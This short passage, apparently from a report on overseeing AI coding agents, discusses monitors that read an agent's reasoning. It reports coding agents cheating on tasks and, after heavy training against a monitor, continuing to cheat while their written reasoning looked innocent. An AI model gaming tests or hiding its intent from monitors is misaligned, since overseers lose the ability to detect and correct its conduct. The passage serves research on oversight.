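An overseer may also be able to read the reasoning that the author model wrote while producing the code. That reasoning may reveal what the author meant to do, while the reviewer can only work out what the code does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a separate model caught coding agents cheating much more often when it could read their reasoning as well as their actions. But when developers trained agents heavily against that monitor, the agents kept cheating while their reasoning looked innocent. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, made agents state a reason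 for each action on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs with cheating. However, the experiment didn't reward agents for hiding it, so the result shows how open these models are by default and may not apply to an author model that is trying to hide a flaw.
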